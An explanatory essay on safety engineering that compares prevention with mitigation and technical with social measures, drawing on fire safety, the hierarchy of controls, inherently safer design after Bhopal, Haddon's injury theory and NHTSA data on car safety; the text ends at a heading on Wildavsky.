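# Prevention, mitigation, and technical and social measures in safety engineering

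## What prevention, mitigation, technical measures and social measures are

Safety engineers try to keep machines, buildings and industrial processes from injuring people and destroying property. Prevention makes an accident less likely, as when a heater switches itself off after tipping over and so reduces the chance of a house fire. Mitigation limits the harm an accident does, as when a fire door limits what a fire can destroy. Measures can also be technical, relying on equipment such as a fire door, or social, relying on arrangements among people such as a fire drill. Much of the debate in the field is about how to divide money and attention among these kinds of measures.

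### Hazard, loss event and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as stored fuel, a moving vehicle or a pathogen. It may exist for decades without hurting anyone. Harm starts with a loss event, the moment when people lose control of the hazard, as when the fuel ignites, the vehicle collides or the pathogen leaks. *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a handbook by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute, defines both terms in much the same way but calls the loss event the "top event".

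Risk combines how likely a loss event is with how much harm it would do. In the simplest version the two are multiplied:

risk = probability of the loss event × size of the loss

Suppose a house has a 1 in 300 chance of a fire in any year, and a fire would do £60,000 of damage. The risk is £200 a year. Halving either the chance of fire or the damage reduces the risk to £100. Halving both reduces it to £50, so the second measure saves only £50 where the first saved £100, and each kind of measure is worth less once the other is in place.

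Very different risks can have the same product of likelihood and consequences. A 1 in 3 chance of losing £600 also comes to £200 a year, but a family that could not afford to rebuild would hardly treat the two situations as equal. Safety engineers therefore often keep the factors separate in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and consequences on the other.

### Prevention and mitigation

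Prevention makes the loss event less likely, or impossible. Mitigation reduces the harm once the loss event has happened, and includes rescue, medical treatment and repair. People informally call mitigation "cure". *Fire Safety in Historic Buildings*, a National Trust for Historic Preservation booklet for owners of old buildings, attributes the outbreak of a fire to a failure of prevention and the destruction to a failure of control.

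When a measure is installed does not determine whether it is prevention or mitigation. A sprinkler installed thirty years before a fire is still mitigation, because it works after ignition. Disaster planners use the word differently. They commonly divide their work into mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery, and by "mitigation" they mean work done well before the event, such as raising houses above flood level or moving them off the flood plain. In climate policy, mitigation means cutting emissions, which is closer to prevention. Readers who move between these fields can easily mistake an argument for one kind of measure for an argument for another.

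People in this debate often quote the proverb that an ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure, usually to argue for prevention. Benjamin Franklin used it in an anonymous letter about house fires, which he sent to his own newspaper in February 1735. In the passage reprinted in The History Blog's *Benjamin Franklin, founding father of firefighting*, he warns Philadelphians against carrying live coals from room to room in an open shovel. According to *Franklin's Philadelphia*, he also used the letter to urge the city to license its chimney sweeps and to praise Boston's firefighting clubs. Franklin supported firefighting as well as prevention, and in December 1736 he helped found the Union Fire Company.

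### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers often draw preventive and mitigating measures on a bow-tie diagram. The knot in the middle is the loss event. On the left are the threats, which are the different ways control could be lost, and on the right are the consequences. Each line from a threat to the knot has preventive barriers on it, and each line from the knot to a consequence has mitigating barriers. Time runs from left to right.

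In a bow-tie diagram of a living-room fire, the threats on the left might be a toppled heater, an electrical fault and a dropped cigarette. A cut-off switch in the heater goes on the first threat's line, and a circuit breaker goes on the second. On the right, a smoke alarm goes between ignition and the death of someone asleep upstairs, and a closed door goes between ignition and the loss of the rest of the house. An analyst then checks each line for gaps and, in this example, finds no barrier between the dropped cigarette and the fire.

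The CCPS handbook requires a preventive barrier to be able to stop its threat completely and on its own, whereas a mitigating barrier need only reduce the consequence. The handbook also covers what it calls degradation factors, which weaken barriers, and the controls that counter them. For example, a flat battery is a degradation factor for a smoke alarm, and a monthly test is the control.

Primatech's *Prevention versus Mitigation Barriers in Bow Tie Analysis*, a note from an American process-safety consultancy, describes further differences between the two types of barrier. Preventive barriers often decay over days, weeks or years before the event, which leaves time to notice. Mitigating barriers fail within minutes or hours after it, so they have to work the first time. Management and engineering departments tend to be responsible for prevention and operating staff for mitigation, which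 can skew investment. An effective mitigating barrier may also hide how weak prevention has become. The consultancy advises against relying on only one type. The note gives no data, so its claims are best treated as the judgement of experienced practitioners.

### The Fire Safety Concepts Tree

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a US non-profit that writes fire codes, publishes a diagram for fire engineers called the Fire Safety Concepts Tree. The top of the tree is an objective, such as saving lives, protecting property or keeping a business running. Two branches lead up to it, "prevent fire ignition" and "manage fire impact". The current edition, the *Guide to the Fire Safety Concepts Tree* (2022), keeps both.

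The branches meet at an OR gate, a logic symbol meaning that either input is enough. Escape routes would be unnecessary if no fire ever started, and so would fire prevention if every fire stayed harmless.

*Fire Protection* (Mehaffey and Bert, 1997), a teaching module for engineering students, divides the prevention of ignition into three approaches: controlling the fuel, controlling the sources of heat, and controlling how the two come together. Its example is a laboratory that needs a solvent. The laboratory could use water instead of a flammable solvent. Failing that, it could choose monochlorobenzene over benzene, because monochlorobenzene must reach about 32°C to give off enough vapour to ignite, while benzene does so at −11°C. It could also ban sparking equipment from the area, or keep the solvent in a separate cabinet.

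The other branch starts from the assumption that a fire will break out. One part deals with the fire, through sprinklers, fire-resistant walls and vents for heat and smoke. The other part deals with the people and property exposed to it. People need an alarm, instructions and a protected way out, or, in a hospital, a safe place for patients who cannot move. Further down, the tree also has AND gates, where several measures must all succeed.

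In practice neither branch of the OR gate is perfect, so the frequency of serious fires is the frequency of ignition multiplied by the fraction of fires that are not kept small. If the house above catches fire once in 300 years on average, and its alarms, doors and sprinklers keep nine fires in ten small, it will have a serious fire once in 3,000 years on average. Halving the number of ignitions would extend that to 6,000 years, as would improving the equipment until it fails in only one fire in twenty. The tree does not show which improvement to buy. Mehaffey and Bert note that designers commonly use both strategies as an extra measure of security, but this leaves open how much to spend on each.

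### Technical and social measures

A technical measure is a safety measure built into equipment, materials or software. A social measure works through law, incentives, training, norms or organisation. IEEE's overview *Fire Safety* similarly uses "fire protection" only for engineered systems and physical barriers, and "fire safety" for a wider field that includes behaviour, planning and regulation.

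With the earlier distinction this gives four cells. For one house fire they might hold the following.

| | Prevention: fewer fires start | Mitigation: a fire does less harm |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A heater that cuts out when it tips over; a circuit breaker | A smoke alarm; a sprinkler; a fire-resistant door |
| Social | Teaching residents to keep heaters away from curtains; licensing chimney sweeps | A rehearsed escape plan; a fire brigade; insurance that pays for rebuilding |

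All four cells have a long history. One example of social prevention is the curfew, a word that comes from the French for "cover fire". The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Fire Prevention Measures* (2011) reports that in 872 the authorities in Oxford had a bell rung at sunset to remind people to put out their indoor fires. The Union Fire Company was an example of social mitigation. Its members promised to bring leather buckets for water and linen bags for rescuing goods. Those who broke the rules paid fines, and under the Founders Online's *Articles of the Union Fire Company* anyone who refused to pay lost his membership. In 1752 Franklin and others added an insurance company, which had to pay £154 for its first burnt house the following year. The History Blog puts that at almost a third of the company's funds.

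Some fire prevention measures work without relying on people to be careful, so the encyclopaedia's further claim that fire prevention "inevitably means changing human behaviour" goes too far. Someone has to choose to buy a heater with a cut-off switch, but the switch then works whether or not the residents are careful. A laboratory that replaces its solvent with water no longer depends on people remembering to keep the solvent away from sparks.

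Technical measures differ in how much has to happen before they protect anyone. Engine Shed's *Improving fire safety in traditional buildings* (2025), guidance from Scotland, separates active measures, which must be triggered, from passive ones, such as walls and ceilings that hold back fire and smoke without being triggered. Sprinklers and alarms are active in this sense. Injury researchers use "passive protection" more broadly, for protection that works without any action by the person protected. By their definition, air bags and sprinklers are passive even though they have to be triggered, but smoke alarms are not, because a sleeping person still has to wake up and leave.

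### Where the labels depend on the case

Whether a measure counts as prevention or mitigation depends on the loss event that the analyst has chosen. A sprinkler mitigates a room fire, but the same sprinkler is prevention if the loss event is a fire that destroys the whole building or a city. Boston's first fire code, of 1653, provides a more extreme example. When and Where in Boston's *Fire safety regulations are established* records that the town bought strong iron hooks for pulling down houses. Pulling down a house did not reduce its owner's loss, but it could keep the fire from spreading to the rest of the street.

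The same thing happens in modern industry, where Primatech gives the control of ignition sources as an example of a barrier on the right-hand, or mitigation, side of a bow-tie diagram. Controlling ignition sources in a house would be prevention, but in a chemical plant the loss event is often the leak, and keeping sparks away from leaked gas limits the harm the leak can do.

Official guidance also varies in where it places the central event of a bow-tie diagram, which separates prevention from mitigation. *Bow Tie Methodology*, from Australia's military aviation safety authority (DASA), requires this "top event" to come before the accident, as an engine failure comes before a crash. It adds that one hazard may need several diagrams because control can be lost in several ways. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* uses structural damage from a fire or explosion in a ship's magazine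 as its central event, then lists structural damage again among the consequences. In that diagram, a system that puts out a magazine fire before it damages the hull is preventive, but it would be mitigation if the central event were ignition. A claim that prevention is better than mitigation therefore means little unless it specifies the event.

The line between technical and social measures is blurred for a different reason, because many measures are both. A building code is a law, but it often specifies materials. Mehaffey and Bert mention that in many large American buildings the structural parts must be noncombustible. Private organisations write the model codes, states and towns adopt them, and local inspectors enforce them, with results that vary from place to place. Concrete provides the physical protection, but a builder may have used it only because an inspector would have refused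 timber.

The evidence is also harder to interpret when technical and social measures are used together. Deaths in American home fires fell from 6,015 in 1978 to 4,050 in 1990, and the ILO Encyclopaedia reports a suggestion that the main reasons were smoke detectors, a technical measure, and fire-safety education, a social one. The two totals don't show how much each contributed, or whether education worked partly by persuading people to install detectors.

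### The two questions

These distinctions raise the practical questions of how much effort to put into preventing harmful events and how much into limiting the damage they cause, and whether to rely on equipment and materials or on rules, incentives, training and organisation.

One view gives priority to removing the hazard. In workplace safety, this view is expressed as a ranking called the hierarchy of controls, which begins with eliminating the hazard and ends with giving workers protective equipment. A rival view puts more weight on limiting damage and on resilience, the general ability to absorb harms, recover from them and adapt, because some events are not foreseen or stopped.

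On the second question, some hold that people will always make mistakes, so engineers should design things to limit the harm mistakes do. Others answer that equipment is installed, maintained and used properly only where law, money, training and management ensure this. Another view, which applies to both questions, is that no single kind of measure is enough. Its best-known form is defence in depth, which uses successive layers of protection so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

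## The case for removing hazards before they cause harm

A hazard that no longer exists cannot hurt anyone, even if a guard breaks or a worker forgets a rule. People who put prevention first therefore ask whether a hazard is needed at all before they ask how to control it. Industrial hygienists, who protect workers from dust, fumes and noise, turned this preference into the hierarchy of controls, and chemical engineers turned it into a way of designing plants.

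### The hierarchy of controls

The version of the hierarchy in the CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency, has five levels. In a print shop whose ink gives off harmful solvent vapour, they might look like this:

1. Elimination: the shop stops printing on packaging that does not need it.
2. Substitution: it switches to plant-based ink.
3. Engineering controls: it puts an exhaust hood over the press.
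4. Administrative controls: it rotates staff so that nobody spends a whole shift at the press.
5. Personal protective equipment: it gives the staff respirators.

More can go wrong with each step down. If the shop stops printing, nothing further has to work. If it switches to plant-based ink, the ink has to be as harmless as the shop believes. A hood needs a working fan and someone to maintain it. Rotation works only if a supervisor enforces it every day, and a respirator protects a worker only if it fits and the worker keeps it clean and wears it all shift.

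The hierarchy of controls favours measures that require less of people day after day. It therefore generally ranks technical measures above social ones, as when it places engineering controls above rules and training. A respirator ranks last, even though it is equipment, because workers have to keep wearing it for it to protect them.

The idea is older than the five-level version. *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace*, a 1985 Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, includes a history of it. In 1938 the committee behind an American standard for protective equipment commented that it was "obviously better to remove the hazard" than to protect the worker against it. In granite cutting, for example, the committee preferred extracting the dust to letting workers breathe through masks. By 1969 the equivalent standard made clean air the primary objective and allowed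 respirators only where engineering controls were not feasible or not yet in place. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, copied that wording into law in 1971. For accidents rather than diseases, the National Safety Council had a similar four-step list: eliminate the hazard, guard it, train people, and give them protective equipment.

Much of the evidence for this order concerns the weakness of the bottom level, personal protective equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment cited an estimate that hearing protectors reduce noise in real workplaces by only about a third as much as in the laboratory. In 40 to 70% of inspections where OSHA measured excessive exposure to air contaminants, inspectors also found faults in the employer's respirator programme. A government survey of eye injuries included 401 workers who had been wearing eye protection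 when they were hurt. In 94% of those cases, the object or chemical went under or around the protection. The lens failed in only 4%, so stronger lenses would have helped very few of these workers. The survey covered only injured people, so it cannot show how many injuries the eye protection prevented.

Another argument for controlling a hazard at its source is that other protections remain available as backups. If an employer encloses a toxic process, workers can still keep respirators at hand in case the enclosure leaks. Workers who rely mainly on respirators have no such backup if one fails.

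The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that a few employers, usually large ones, had controlled hazards successfully with respirators, so the case for engineering controls does not prove that every such control is better than every respirator. At OSHA's hearings, almost every safety professional endorsed the hierarchy of controls in principle, but many argued that it should not apply to their own industry. Employers also objected to the expense. For one group of industries, OSHA estimated that meeting its lead standard would cost nearly $130 million a year with engineering controls and about $78 million with respirators.

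### Prevention through design

Elimination and substitution, the top levels of the hierarchy, are often hard to apply in an existing factory. Replacing a toxic chemical, for example, may mean replacing the machines that use it. The same change may cost almost nothing during design, when the CDC notes that elimination and substitution can be the cheapest options. Prevention through design is the practice of applying the hierarchy while people are still planning equipment, buildings and ways of working.

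*The Evolution of Prevention Through Design and Risk Assessment* (American Society of Safety Professionals, 2019) describes an early example. In the 1970s, engineers at a Chevrolet engine plant in Flint, Michigan, began requiring suppliers to include noise controls in their bids. One supplier found that offsetting the teeth on a milling cutter reduced vibration, which made the machine quieter and left a better surface on the metal.

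Designers can still miss hazards that other people know about. In the 1980s, many in the car industry believed that a single power switch would make a large machine safe to repair, because workers would do all repairs with the power off, but maintenance workers knew many of their tasks needed power. Reviews under the current American standard therefore bring workers, managers, designers and safety specialists together before anyone builds the machine, according to the CDC's *Prevention through Design Process*.

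Gressel (2005), in *Hierarchy of Controls and Inherently Safe Design*, observed that industrial hygienists had become very good at ventilation, work rules and protective equipment, but sometimes skipped the top of the hierarchy, elimination and substitution, perhaps because they thought these too difficult or expensive.

### Inherently safer design

In 1974, leaking hydrocarbon exploded at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killing 28 people. Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009) attributes the size of the leak to the process. Only 6% of the hydrocarbon reacted on each pass through the plant, so the plant had to recirculate much of it.

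Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British chemical company ICI, drew a general lesson. Engineers had been asking how to keep large stocks of dangerous material under control, and he thought they should first ask whether they needed such large stocks. According to CEP (2012), an American chemical engineering magazine, he made the argument in a lecture in 1977 and published it in 1978 as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". The approach became known as inherently safer design. It has four main principles, which Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, illustrated with cases from industry:

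- Use less, or "minimise". A European company used to store many tonnes of phosgene, a poisonous gas, for use in a later step. It built a small unit that made phosgene on demand and fed it straight into that step.
- Substitute. A public swimming pool can disinfect its water with a solid chlorine compound in place of cylinders of chlorine gas.
- Moderate, which means using the material in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions. One plant replaced pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water. The distance at which a leak would be dangerous fell by a factor of up to ten, depending on the weather and the leak.
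- Simplify. Hendershot once worked in a plant where the layout of the control room did not match the layout of the equipment, much like a stove whose knobs do not line up with its burners. A matching layout removes one way of making a mistake.

Hendershot ranked these inherent measures above passive ones, such as a vessel strong enough to contain a runaway reaction. He ranked active measures, such as alarms and automatic shut-offs, third and procedures last. He added that this order usually holds and that most plants need all four types.

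Only some of the principles count as prevention in the sense used so far. Replacing a flammable solvent with water makes a solvent fire impossible. Storing less solvent makes a fire smaller but no less likely to start. Kletz's slogan covers both, because it concerns how much harm the material could do in the worst case.

He asked that in designing new plants "we make a low inventory one of our aims". In the past, he wrote, designers had not consciously thought about this. He did not call for a ban on large stocks, which he thought would often be unavoidable.

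### Bhopal

Supporters of inherently safer design most often point to the disaster at Bhopal, India, where a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide made pesticide. One step of the process produced methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid, which the plant stored in tanks until a later step used it up.

On the night of 2 December 1984, about a tonne of water got into a tank in Bhopal holding some 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC), according to FABIG's *Union Carbide India Ltd (UCIL), Bhopal, India, 02 December 1984*. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* leaves open whether this was a maintenance error or sabotage. MIC reacts with water to produce heat, which speeds up the reaction. According to *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, an operator noticed at 23:00 that the pressure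 was above normal but still within the tank's working range. By 00:15 it was rising rapidly. A relief valve then opened, and the gas drifted over nearby housing. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) puts the release at over 40 tons.

The plant had several safeguards between the tank and its neighbours.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Condition that night |
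|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC near 0°C, so that any reaction would be slow | Off since June; the tank was at 15–20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of a reaction | Disconnected |
| Spare tank | Take MIC from a tank in trouble | Not empty |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby since 23 October, and too small for this release |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Out of service for maintenance |
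| Water curtain | Wash gas out of the air | Reached 10 metres; the gas came out at 30 metres or more |
| Public siren | Warn the neighbours | Sounded at about 2:30, after some 40 tonnes had escaped |

The account of the months of decline comes from the timeline in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (1985). *The Crime of Union Carbide*, a page on a campaign website, quotes matching statements about the refrigeration, the scrubber and the flare from the company's own report. The details of the spare tank and the scrubber's capacity come from the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019). It gives the height of the release as 30 metres, while the French Ministry for Sustainable Development (2014), which also records the late siren, gives 40. The water curtain was too short to reach either height.

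Better maintenance would have restored the refrigeration, the alarm and the flare, but the water curtain would still have been too short and the scrubber too small. Engineers had designed the water curtain for leaks near the ground, such as from a failed pump seal, not for a whole tank boiling off through a high stack.

Kletz thought most commentators had missed the main point, which was that storing MIC was convenient but not essential. MIC was neither the raw material nor the product. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, he argued that the plant could have used the MIC as it made it, so the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of "a hundred tons from a tank". Other accounts say less than half that amount escaped, but the lower figure would barely weaken the comparison.

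The change may not have been easy. According to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, part of the plant worked in batches, so the design required some MIC storage, though the plant was supposed to keep the volume to a minimum. That fairly describes the plant as built, but Kletz was talking about the plant that Union Carbide could have built. The phosgene unit in Europe suggests that making a toxic intermediate on demand was practical, at least for some processes. Even without a redesign, the operators could have reduced the amount of MIC that could escape. About 83 tonnes remained on site when they shut down the MIC production unit on 23 October, and they could have used up more of it before December.

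Nobody knows how many people died because, according to the IChemE database, no one knew how many people lived in the shanty town next to the plant. The database lists an official toll of 2,153 and unofficial estimates above 16,000. FABIG lists 3,787 deaths, and a later IChemE article puts the number above 10,000, with around 500,000 people exposed.

Kletz reported that within a year many chemical companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates. If so, the companies could have done without those stocks all along, as he had argued in 1978.

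### Clean water in American cities

Public health offers evidence on a much larger scale. Infectious diseases caused 44% of deaths in major American cities in 1900 and 18% in 1936, according to *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005) by the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller. Antibiotics came into general use only in the 1940s, so they cannot explain the decline.

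Cutler and Miller studied 13 cities that had started to filter and chlorinate their water at different times. If clean water was saving lives, deaths should have dropped in each city after it began treating its water, not everywhere at once. They estimated that clean water accounted for nearly half of the fall in total mortality in these cities and three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality.

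D. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees reached a very different conclusion in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2022). They studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940 and also examined sewage treatment and bacteriological standards for milk, which cities were introducing in the same decades. They found that none of these measures contributed substantially to the fall in total or infant mortality. The results may differ partly because studying water alone can lead researchers to credit it with improvements that had other causes. Mortality was also already falling, so every estimate depends on how far it would have fallen anyway.

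The later study has broader data, and it makes the claim that clean water accounted for half the decline hard to rely on. It does not support the idea that medicine was responsible, since most of the fall still came before the drugs. Other possible causes include better food, housing and incomes, but few of the candidates are safety measures in the engineer's sense. Filtration is also an engineering control, on the third level of the hierarchy, rather than elimination, because it leaves the sewage in the river and puts a barrier between the pathogens and the people who drink the water.

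### Objections and replies

Substitutes can bring hazards of their own. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of carbon tetrachloride, which replaced petroleum naphtha and turned out to be toxic. Some of its replacements then came under suspicion as well. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable, or sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers replaced them with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were far safer in a kitchen but later proved to damage the environment.

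Hendershot replies that a design can be inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Designers should therefore list all the hazards of both options before they switch. For instance, replacing a flammable solvent with high-pressure carbon dioxide removes a fire risk and adds a pressure risk, and an engineer can weigh one against the other. This is good advice for known trade-offs, but it would not have helped the refrigerator makers of the 1930s, who did not know that CFCs would damage the ozone layer.

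Some hazards cannot be removed because they are what people want from the product. Jensen (2007), in *Risk Reduction Strategies*, mentions the teeth of a saw, dynamite and cars. Petrol has to burn to work as fuel, and a car fast enough to be useful is fast enough to hurt someone. Kletz's followers concede this but point out that elimination is only one of their options. A refinery can hold less petrol, and a town can lower the speed limit outside a school. Household water can be hot enough to use without scalding. Hendershot cites a recommendation to keep it at or below 125°F (about 52°C), made because some 300 young children a day were going to American emergency rooms with burns from hot tap water.

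The most difficult objection is that people can remove only the hazards they have recognised. Hendershot's partial answer is to treat small failures and near misses as warnings, and to ask first whether a redesign could eliminate the hazard. Using less of a dangerous material also gives some protection against unforeseen accidents. At Bhopal, anyone who knew that MIC was dangerous could have seen that a smaller stock would do less harm, even without foreseeing how water would enter the tank. But people cannot plan to remove a hazard they do not suspect, as happened with CFCs, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky built much of his case for resilience on such hazards.

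## The case for limiting damage and recovering

Drivers fall asleep, pilots misjudge landings and workers slip on ladders, and nobody expects to prevent every such accident. People who prioritize limiting damage therefore study what happens once control is lost. Some want equipment that makes familiar accidents, such as car crashes, survivable. Others worry more about unforeseen dangers and want society to have general means of responding to them.

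### People who survived long falls

Hugh De Haven, an American inventor, became interested in limiting crash injuries through his own accident. In 1917, when he was training as a pilot in Canada, another trainee used his plane as a target for gunnery practice and flew into it. Both aircraft fell about 500 feet. De Haven survived with a ruptured liver, gall bladder and pancreas. After looking at the wreckage, he blamed the worst of these injuries on the large pointed buckle of his safety belt. The other pilot's recklessness had caused the collision, but a different buckle would have spared De Haven much of the harm.

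He later collected newspaper reports of people who had fallen from great heights and lived. In a 1942 paper on survival in falls of 50 to 150 feet, he worked out the forces in eight such cases. The height of a fall determines how fast a person is moving on impact, but the force on the body also depends on how far the person travels while stopping:

average force ≈ body weight × (height of fall ÷ stopping distance)

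Someone who falls 100 feet and stops within one inch experiences an average force of about 1,200 times their weight. If soft earth gives way by six inches, the force drops to about 200 times their weight. De Haven concluded that a person can withstand roughly that much for an instant if the force is spread across the body. He later estimated that hitting a surface that dents by five or six inches at 50 mph would put less force on the head than slipping and hitting ice.

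De Haven inferred that designers of cars and aircraft could prevent many injuries without preventing the accidents. They could pad or move the parts that people hit, and make them bend. These changes would help whether a drunk driver, a burst tyre or fog caused the accident. Haddon, in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), credited De Haven with the first competent work on injury itself. Most earlier researchers had looked for failings in the people who had the accidents.

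Eight survivors cannot show how often people survive such falls, because De Haven did not count the people who died in similar ones. But he only needed to show that the body's limits were high enough for better design to be worthwhile. The question was relevant to *War Medicine*, the journal that published his paper, because military planes were landing faster and more pilots were dying. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, a later article on injury research, reports that further work confirmed his findings and indicated that most fatal injuries are preventable.

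### Injury as a transfer of energy

William Haddon, a doctor who became a senior American road-safety official, turned De Haven's approach into a general theory. He compared injuries with infectious diseases. Malaria requires a parasite, which a mosquito carries to the patient. Similarly, Haddon argued, a burn requires heat and a broken leg requires mechanical energy, and a hot rivet or a moving car carries that energy to the body. Injury occurs when energy arrives in amounts, or at rates, that the body cannot withstand. The psychologist James Gibson had published the same idea in 1961, and Haddon reached it independently three months later.

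A few injuries need a separate explanation. Drowning and carbon monoxide poisoning interfere with the body's use of energy, and frostbite comes from too little heat rather than too much.

A practical advantage of the theory is that people can often reduce injuries without knowing exactly why accidents happen. Insulation on an electric wire protects anyone who touches it, whether they were careless, confused or pushed. Haddon also pointed out that evacuating the area around a burning chemical plant protects people even if nobody knows which chemicals are in the smoke.

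In 1970 Haddon published ten strategies for limiting damage from energy, in a short article called "On the Escape of Tigers". He later widened them to cover hazards of every type. The 1980 version, with some of his examples, reads roughly as follows:

1. Do not create the hazard: do not produce plutonium.
2. Create less of it: reduce the speed of vehicles.
3. Prevent its release: bolt the roof of a mine.
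4. Change how fast or where it is released: fit brakes or shut-off valves.
5. Separate it from people in time or space: build walkways over it, or evacuate.
6. Put a barrier in between: give surgeons gloves.
7. Change its basic qualities: use roadside poles that break away when a car hits them.
8. Make people or things more resistant: immunise people, or build houses to withstand earthquakes.
9. Start countering the damage: free trapped miners.
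10. Repair and rehabilitate: provide surgery and therapy, or rebuild after a fire.

Haddon's list overlaps with the hierarchy of controls, which also begins with not creating the hazard. Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, apply that strategy by asking whether manufacturers need to make all-terrain vehicles or certain handguns at all. But the hierarchy of controls ends with protective equipment, while Haddon's list also includes rescue, medical treatment and rebuilding.

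Haddon judged measures by how much harm they removed. He argued that earlier measures are not better merely because they come earlier, but he did not claim that later ones are always better. In his example of polio, closing swimming pools kept children away from the virus, while vaccination made them resistant to it. Vaccination acts later in the chain of events, but it worked better and did not require children to keep changing their behaviour.

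Haddon's ten strategies include nothing about helping people perform safely, for instance through training or clear instructions, a weakness Jensen shows by comparing them with later lists. The strategies are mainly about protecting people's bodies, though the same people also drive the cars and run the machines.

### The Haddon matrix

Haddon's other planning tool, the Haddon matrix, does include what people do. It is a table whose rows divide an accident into the phases before, during and after the event. Its columns cover the person, the vehicle or other object that delivers the energy, and the physical and social surroundings. Haddon's 1980 example was a worker caught in an industrial machine. *A life course approach to injury prevention* fills in the matrix for car crashes in general.

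For a single crash, suppose that a tired driver skids off a wet road at night and hits a pole. The matrix might list these measures:

| | Driver | Car | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Rests first; slows down in the rain | Good tyres and brakes | Skid-resistant road; speed limit |
| During the crash | Wears a seat belt | Air bag; collapsible steering column | Pole that breaks away |
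| After the crash | Calls for help, if able to | Fuel tank that does not leak; doors that still open | Ambulance service; trauma surgery; rehabilitation |

Prevention fills the top row, and mitigation fills the other two. The middle row covers the crash itself. According to Haddon, the forces in a crash usually do their damage in well under a tenth of a second, too fast for the driver to do anything useful. Every measure in that row therefore has to be in place before the crash, and the driver can contribute only by having fastened the seat belt.

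A planner can use the matrix to see which cells have received attention and money and which are empty. For example, a town that has spent its whole budget on speed cameras and driver education may notice that it has never considered the poles. But a cell may be empty because no cheap or effective measure belongs in it. Haddon called his matrix and his list aids to thinking, and said they gave no formula for a particular case. To choose between cells, a planner needs evidence of what each measure achieves.

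### Lives saved in cars

Cars provide some of the best evidence of this type, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has evaluated vehicle safety equipment since 1975. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (NHTSA, 2015), the agency's analyst Charles Kahane estimated that safety equipment in cars, pickup trucks, SUVs and vans saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. The number saved each year rose from 115 in 1960, when a few people used lap belts, to 27,621 in 2012. Kahane calculated the total with a statistical model, so despite its apparent precision, it is an estimate of how many people would have died in older vehicles.

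Limiting the harm from crashes seems to have saved most of those lives. Seat belts alone account for about 330,000, or more than half, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Air bags, child seats and collapsible steering columns also work only once a crash has begun.

Electronic stability control helps to prevent crashes. It senses when a car is starting to skid and brakes individual wheels to keep it pointing where the driver is steering. Separate estimates for 2015 allow a comparison with crash protection:

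| Equipment | What it does | Estimated lives saved in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | Protects people in a crash | 13,941 |
| Frontal air bags | Protects people in a crash | 2,573 |
| Child restraints | Protects people in a crash | 266 |
| Electronic stability control | Helps the driver avoid a crash | 1,949 |

The crash protection figures come from NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2015 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2016), and the last row from its *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017). Seat belts and air bags together saved more than eight times as many lives as stability control.

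That ratio partly reflects timing, because nearly every car had seat belts in 2015, while many older cars still lacked stability control. The estimate for stability control had more than doubled since 2011, when it was 896. Either technology could also save some of the same drivers, since stability control may prevent a crash that a belt would have helped the driver survive. Better crash avoidance would therefore reduce the number of lives credited to belts, even if belts remained just as effective.

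Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision, has since strengthened the case for prevention. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported that cars with this system and a collision warning ran into the back of other vehicles about half as often as similar cars without them. In 2024 NHTSA estimated that a rule requiring automatic braking on new cars and light trucks would save at least 360 lives a year. This is far fewer than seat belts save, partly because rear-end collisions are common but seldom fatal, and partly because manufacturers were already fitting the system to many cars. Automatic braking also limits damage, since a car that brakes too late to avoid a collision still hits more slowly.

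Crash protection has two weaknesses that totals of lives saved do not show. Seat belts protect only people who wear them, and NHTSA estimated that another 2,804 people would have survived in 2015 if everyone had buckled up. Protective equipment can also cause injuries. The Safety Institute of Australia's *Control* (2012) cites 169 deaths of American children from air bags since 1992. It found no reports of such deaths in Australia, where belt use was high and designers could make air bags less forceful. Air bags save thousands of people, far more than the number of American children they killed, but the death of a child who would have survived without one is a serious harm.

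Vehicle equipment was only one reason driving became safer. Safety+Health's *NHTSA: Safer vehicles have saved 600K lives* reports that the death rate among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012, and lists safety technology as one of four main factors. The evidence from cars still shows that limiting damage can save lives on a very large scale, at least when the accident is familiar. Car crashes are familiar because engineers have seen millions of them and can stage more in a laboratory.

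### Wildavsky on dangers nobody has foreseen

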